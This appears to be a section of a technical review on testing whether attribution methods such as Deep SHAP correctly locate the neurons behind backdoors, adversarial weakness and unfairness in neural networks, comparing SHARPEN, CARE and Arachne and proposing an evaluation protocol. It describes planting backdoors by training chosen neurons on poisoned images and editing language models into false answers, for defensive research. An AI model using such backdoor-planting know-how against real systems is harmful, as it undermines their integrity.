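A score that hardly changes when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones cannot be a good guide to those weights. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in 2018 for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied it to a range of methods that, like DeepLIFT, pass scores backwards by modified rules. They randomised the layers of two large image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, one after another, starting at the output, and compared the resulting score maps with the originals.

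DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. The others produced almost the same map even after the later layers had lost everything they had learned. Most also produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one, so they could not have shown why a network chose the attacker's class.

The cause is easiest to see in rules that pass back only positive scores. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its score to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. If the left-hand neuron starts with the whole score, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. Starting with the right-hand neuron reverses these numbers, so after three layers the scores are nearly the same in both cases. DeepLIFT avoids this because its positive and negative scores can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues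 blocked that influence, DeepLIFT's scores converged too.

This is reassuring for Deep SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. But passing the randomisation test shows only that the scores depend on the weights, not that the ranking is right. The test is trivial in the last hidden layer, because randomising a neuron's outgoing weight is bound to change its score. Methods that switch neurons off measure the network's actual output, so they avoid the failure this test detects.

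A repairer can test a layer's scores by randomising the weights of the layers above it in a copy of the network and running Deep SHAP again. If most of the same neurons stay in the top-K, their scores probably reflect how strongly they respond to the images rather than how the network uses their outputs.

### Checking whether a ranking is stable

Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Someone repairing a network can catch some misleading rankings by changing one choice at a time and rescoring the neurons.

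**The random seed.** Sampled Shapley values depend on which random orderings of the neurons the computer draws. Suppose the neurons on either side of the cut-off score 0.050 and 0.048, each with a standard error of 0.002. If these are their true values and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the two neurons have about a 24% chance of swapping places in a new run. The repairer should run the sampling at least twice and count how many neurons appear in both top-K lists. Two lists of 20 filters picked at random from 512 would share fewer than one on average. If she plans to remove every neuron on the list, their order matters little. A simple count is then better than Marques-Silva's measure, which gives only 0.42 when the same five features appear in reverse order.

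Deep SHAP gives the same result for the same inputs, so rerunning it unchanged doesn't check the scores. The repairer can split the triggered images in half and score each half separately. If the resulting lists differ much more than they do between seeds, the cause is probably either too few images or neurons that are responding to the subjects of the photographs.

**The baseline.** Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that a neutral baseline may not exist. In their example, a linear model is scored against a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the two versions of the model make the same predictions. When a ranking changes with the baseline, collecting more data may not resolve the difference, because each baseline involves a different comparison. The repairer should use the baseline closest to the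 change she intends to make. For example, if she will hold neurons at their average output on clean images, she should score them against that average.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. With enough orders, the five-neuron backdoor puts E first whatever the seed. But signs of the problem are visible in the individual contributions, though not in their averages. In each order, one of A, B, C and D gets 0.7 and the other three get nothing, while E always gets 0.3. After ten orders, the standard error is about 0.1 for each of the four and zero for E, and the four scores always sum to exactly 0.7.

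When SHAP values shift among several neurons from one run to the next but their total barely changes, the repairer should test those neurons as a group, switching them off one after another. If attack success falls sharply only when the last one is switched off, the neurons are redundant, and she has to deal with all of them. If it falls sharply as soon as the first is switched off, the attack depends on all of them, and she can choose the one whose removal harms accuracy least.

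## Testing whether the right place was found

A ranking can stay the same with new seeds and baselines and still pick the wrong neurons. A successful repair doesn't show that the ranking was right either, because the search might have done just as well with other neurons. Running the same repair on neurons that the ranking did not pick tests this.

### Random and bottom-ranked neurons

Sun and colleagues did this for three of SHARPEN's repairs. They ran the search on the K neurons with the highest scores, on K random neurons, and on the K neurons with the lowest scores. The table shows how far the fault fell and then how far accuracy fell, each as a percentage of its starting value.

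| Fault | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (BadNets, VGG13) | 99.12 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 1.53 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Adversarial weakness (VGG13) | 95.00 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.06 |
| Racial unfairness (income data) | 90.80 / 2.37 | 36.36 / 1.54 | 16.67 / 3.05 |

For the two attacks, the choice of neurons accounted for almost all of the difference in results. The researchers had tuned K and the weights of the objective on this same backdoored VGG13. That favours the top-ranked neurons, but it can hardly explain a gap of more than 98 points.

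The result for racial unfairness is weaker, because random neurons achieved 40% of the reduction in divergence that the top-ranked ones did. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between two groups' approval rates, so the gap shrank by about 70% with the top-ranked neurons, 20% with random ones and 9% with the bottom-ranked ones. Random neurons may have done this well partly because the network was small. An income network in an earlier repair study had only 139 neurons. If SHARPEN's was similar and K was 20, a random set would share about three neurons with the top 20.

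Sun and colleagues also suggest that the bottom-ranked neurons matter more for normal performance than for the fault. The accuracy figures fit this only for racial unfairness. In both image cases, changing the bottom-ranked neurons reduced accuracy less than changing the top-ranked ones did.

The paper does not report how many random sets the researchers tried or which layers the neurons came from. The layers could matter a lot. In a VGG13 of the usual design, adapted to CIFAR-10's small images, about half of all activations are in the first two layers, and only about 5% are in the last two convolutional layers and the two wide fully connected ones. A random draw over all activations would therefore yield mostly early filters. Even if any 20 late-layer neurons would work for the repair, the top-ranked neurons would still easily beat such a draw. In that case, the experiment would support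 SHARPEN's choice of layers but not its choice of neurons within them.

### The same neurons with a different search

When Sun and colleagues kept the neurons SHARPEN had selected but replaced the CMA-ES search with RACOS, the average reduction in unfairness rose from 78.05% to 87.40%. They conclude that the repair works largely because the localisation is accurate, since its success does not depend on one search method.

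That conclusion needs a further comparison, with RACOS working on random neurons. Without it, both searches may have succeeded because they are good searches rather than because the right neurons were chosen. The researchers also ran this test on fairness, the only one of the three faults that changing random neurons had done much to fix, so swapping the search method on the backdoor would have been more informative.

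The choice of search method can make a large difference to the repair. For gender in the income data, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 57% with CMA-ES and by 97% with RACOS, although localisation had picked the same neurons both times. The rival system IDNN reduced it by 72%, which is better than SHARPEN with CMA-ES but worse than SHARPEN with RACOS.

### How rival systems find neurons

The same difficulty affects every comparison between complete repair systems, because they differ in both how they find neurons and how they change them. CARE, the system with the 139-neuron income network, comes from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, a different group from SHARPEN's. It sets one neuron to a fixed value, runs the network on many inputs and records the average amount of misbehaviour:

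$$\text{attribution of neuron } x = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \mid do(x = \beta)\,\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is the fixed value, and $do$ means that the experimenter sets the neuron to that value instead of waiting for inputs that produce it. The fault is measured by $y$. For a backdoor, $y$ is the network's output for the attacker's class. For unfairness, it is the difference between the outputs for two records that differ only in the sensitive attribute. CARE passes the top 10% of neurons to particle swarm optimisation, a search in which each candidate repair moves towards the best solutions that it and the others have found.

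CARE intervenes on one neuron at a time, so whether it finds a backdoor that uses two neurons, A and B, depends on the input images. If either neuron alone is enough to start the backdoor, the test on clean images finds both, because setting A or B to the value it takes on a triggered image starts the backdoor. The test on triggered images misses them, because when one is set to zero, the other still carries the backdoor. If the backdoor needs both neurons, only the test on triggered images finds them, because setting either one to zero stops the backdoor.

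Arachne, which Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, scores individual weights and considers only those leading into the output layer. It proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, using the inputs that the network gets wrong.
2. Keep the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each faulty input.
3. Calculate each remaining weight's forward impact, which is the weight times the activation it multiplies.
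4. Keep the Pareto front, the weights that no other weight beats on both measures.

Forward impact is the same product SHARPEN uses to choose weights within a neuron. It can be large for a weight that contributes just as much on benign inputs. NeuRecoverLite, in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), reduces this problem by looking for weights that affected the network's output on inputs it got wrong but not on those it got right.

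SHARPEN describes INNER as a method that finds neurons using model probes and neuron routing, then optimises them. A probe is usually a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether an image contains a trigger. It can succeed even if later layers ignore those activations, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

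SHARPEN's lead of 5.78 points over CARE against adversarial attacks could thus come from Deep SHAP, from CMA-ES or from the objective that CMA-ES minimises. The comparison shows which complete system did better, but not whether SHAP was responsible.

### Holding the repair step fixed

CARE's own experiments come closer to isolating the effect of localisation. CARE ran the same particle swarm on equal numbers of neurons chosen in different ways. It also let the swarm adjust all the weights, within the time CARE's search had taken. The averages below come from its individual results for six fairness repairs, three backdoors and three aircraft collision-avoidance networks that broke safety rules.

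| Neurons chosen by | Fall in unfairness | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Fall in backdoor success | Fall in safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 62% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Random choice | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| No selection (all weights) | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

For backdoors, this agrees with SHARPEN's result that changing random neurons was nearly useless. For unfairness, changing random neurons reduced the fault more than changing the causally chosen ones, but lowered accuracy about eight times as much. One possible explanation is that damaging a network can make it fairer. A network that approves everybody treats all groups alike, and changing many different sets of neurons could make a network behave more like this. A fairness repair is therefore weak evidence about where the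 fault lies unless the researchers also compare accuracy. In SHARPEN's fairness test, changing random neurons lowered accuracy only a little, so damage is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

These results are good evidence that localisation can matter when the search stays the same. Choosing neurons by gradient, a plausible method, left most of the backdoor in place on average. But CARE's experiment did not include SHAP, and SHARPEN's control did not include causal attribution or gradients, so neither shows whether Deep SHAP finds better neurons than those methods do.

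Arachne's comparison has the advantage that every method chose weights from the same layer. Sohn and colleagues tried to correct one misclassified image at a time and repeated the repair 30 times. With the full localisation method, 63% of repairs succeeded on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. With gradients alone, the rates were 27% and 20%, and with randomly chosen weights, no repairs succeeded.

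However, the methods were not allowed the same number of weights. The two simpler ones chose one weight per faulty image, which meant one weight in this experiment. Full localisation could choose several, and it chose about five on average in a later experiment with five faulty images. The output layer of the traffic-sign network had $4{,}096 \times 43 = 176{,}128$ weights, so changing one at random was unlikely to work, and it never did. A fairer test would have let each method choose five weights.

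The more recent FairFLRep ablation by Openja and colleagues concerns what to measure during localisation, not whether SHAP ranks neurons better than other methods do.

### Planting faults at known weights

All these experiments judge localisation by its effect on repair, because nobody knows where the fault is. Sohn and colleagues point out that researchers cannot compile a benchmark of the causes of a network's mistakes, as they can for ordinary software, because no programmer introduced those causes.

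Researchers can deliberately plant faults in a network's weights. In *SpectAcle*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 13 working control systems, including one for a car's adaptive cruise control, and altered weights in their neural networks to make 6,067 faulty versions. SpectAcle runs each faulty version through tests and records how often each weight strongly influenced the network's decisions in the tests that failed and in those that passed. Formulas from ordinary software debugging turn these counts into suspicion scores. The method found most of the planted faults.

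This kind of benchmark needs no repair step, so a good repair search cannot make up for poor localisation. But an altered weight in an otherwise sound network differs from a backdoor, which training can spread over many weights. SpectAcle also traces influence by forward impact, so its success doesn't show that Shapley scores would work.

For backdoors, a researcher could start with a clean network, freeze all the weights except those of ten chosen neurons, and train those ten on poisoned images until the attack works. The score would be the number of these neurons among the ten that the method ranks highest. If all ten were in a layer of 512 filters, ten random guesses from that layer would find 0.2 of them on average.

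SHARPEN would have an unfair advantage in this test because it uses a clean reference model. Subtracting the reference model's weights from the faulty network's would reveal all ten neurons without any Shapley values. The same subtraction is worth trying on ordinary backdoors. If SHARPEN does no better than subtraction there, Deep SHAP adds nothing to what the reference model already provides.

Scoring the answers is also difficult. Frozen neurons in later layers may pass on the signal from the ten altered ones, and Deep SHAP may rank these frozen neurons highly. They count as errors if the task is to find the weights that training changed, but they may still be good places to stop the attack.

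### Responsibility and editability

Finding the neurons that cause a fault is a different task from finding neurons that can fix it. The triggered stop sign from earlier has a score of 9 for the attacker's class and 4 for "stop sign". Suppose one neuron in the last hidden layer outputs 0 for every image, so its Shapley value is zero. Its only outgoing weight that matters is −1, to the attacker's class. If a repairer changes its incoming weights so that it outputs 6 whenever the trigger is present, the score for the attacker's class falls to 3, and the attack fails because "stop sign" now has the higher score.

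The repair works, but this neuron had no part in the backdoor, and the neurons that produced the 9 points still produce them. Conversely, a search may make little progress with a neuron that carries much of a backdoor, because the neuron also contributes so much to correct outputs.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested how closely the two tasks are related in language models. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and located each one by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In one example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle from 92% to 0.1%. The method then restores the activations of a few neighbouring layers from an undisturbed run and measures how much of the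 right answer's probability returns. Layers that bring back much of the lost probability appear to carry the fact.

The researchers then edited various layers to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether the edits worked better in the layers that tracing had identified. With ROME, an editing method whose usual layer was chosen using average tracing results, the layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success on its own. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

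ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers then tried four other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods, looking for tasks that might be more closely connected with tracing. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly connected with success when the editing task used the same noisy input as tracing.

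Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing would then show where the model carries a fact, which may not be the best place to change it. They do not conclude that tracing gives wrong answers.

### When random heads work just as well

A later study, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), shows how a weak edit can make localisation look better than it is. Wang and Veitch used a seven-billion-parameter language model and questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose probes did best.

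The first test used a simple edit that adds to each head's output the average difference between its activations for true and false answers. Editing the selected heads improved the model's answers significantly more than editing random sets of 16 heads, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. This suggested that localisation had worked.

Then they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did many of the same random sets. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If editing any one of several unrelated heads can match full fine-tuning, a successful edit at one of them is no evidence that truthfulness is located there.

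SHARPEN's control resembles the first of these experiments, since repairing the selected neurons worked and repairing random ones did not. To find out whether it would also resemble the second, someone would have to repeat it with a stronger search. The simplest way would be to train the weights of the same random neurons by gradient descent on the same images. If that removed the backdoor, Deep SHAP would have found neurons that CMA-ES can repair easily, which is useful for repair but doesn't show that the backdoor was in the selected neurons.

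We can learn little about SHARPEN from the 3.2% figure, because it comes from a different localisation method, which compares layers instead of neurons, and from edits that replace facts in GPT-J, a language model. In such models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers also receive, which may make it easy for one layer to override another. VGG networks have no running total. They can still contain an override like the one in the stop-sign example, but we can't use the GPT-J result to estimate how often a search would find one.

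The warning applies less to pruning, because a deleted neuron cannot produce any new output and so a search cannot turn it into an override. If removing a few high-ranking neurons ends an attack and removing random ones from the same layers does not, that is better evidence that the high-ranking neurons were responsible than a successful rewrite would be.

SHARPEN's clean reference model allows another test that requires no search. The repairer copies the clean network's weights into the top-ranked neurons of the faulty network and measures attack success. If the attack no longer works, the altered weights in those neurons were necessary for it. She then copies the altered weights into the same neurons of the clean network. If the attack now works there, those weights are sufficient to produce it in that network. She should repeat both steps with random neurons from the same layers, because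 mixing the weights of two networks can itself cause damage.

### A protocol for testing localisation

A fair test of SHAP-based localisation would change only the method that picks the neurons. It could run as follows:

1. Set aside images for testing only. Put the trigger on them exactly as the attacker does, and also in slightly different positions, sizes and colours, because a repair can block one exact pattern and miss its variants. If the defender worked with a reconstructed trigger, test with the original. For adversarial weakness, make new attacks against the repaired network.

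2. Draw random sets that match the top-ranked neurons layer by layer. If SHARPEN picks 20 neurons in each of four layers, every random set should have 20 from each of those layers too, with the same number of adjustable weights. With 99 such sets, top-ranked neurons that were really no better than random would have only a 1% chance of beating them all. SHARPEN's search took 24 seconds on VGG13, so running it on 99 sets would take about 40 minutes.

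3. Give the same search to rival methods. These should include sampled Shapley values, causal attribution, gradients and, where there is a clean reference model, the plain difference in weights. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) lists other candidates, such as GenMuNN, which ranks weights by their effect on predictions. Pruning the same neurons as well as rewriting them would help to separate responsibility from editability.

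4. Keep the budgets equal. Every method should get the same images, the same number of weights to adjust and the same number of candidate repairs. It should also get the same amount of tuning, since the best K for Deep SHAP may not suit gradients. Report the time for localisation separately, including any training of a reference model.

5. Repeat everything with different seeds and on several networks that the researchers have trained and poisoned separately. Repeated searches on one network show how much the search depends on luck. They don't show whether the localisation method would work on the next network. Report the spread of the results for attack success and accuracy, and give accuracy for each class.

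6. Fine-tune each repaired network on clean images for a few epochs, and measure attack success after each one. Do the same with an unrepaired copy to see what fine-tuning achieves by itself.

SHARPEN's experiments do not include this last check, which could expose a repair that works by overriding the backdoor. In the stop-sign example, the attack fails as long as the altered neuron outputs 6 on triggered images. Fine-tuning changes the layers below that neuron, and clean images don't contain the trigger, so they can't correct the neuron's response to it. If its output drifts down to 4, the attacker's class wins again by 5 to 4. If the attack returned after repairs to random neurons but not after repairs to the top-ranked ones, that would be evidence for the ranking, even if both repairs had looked equally good at first.
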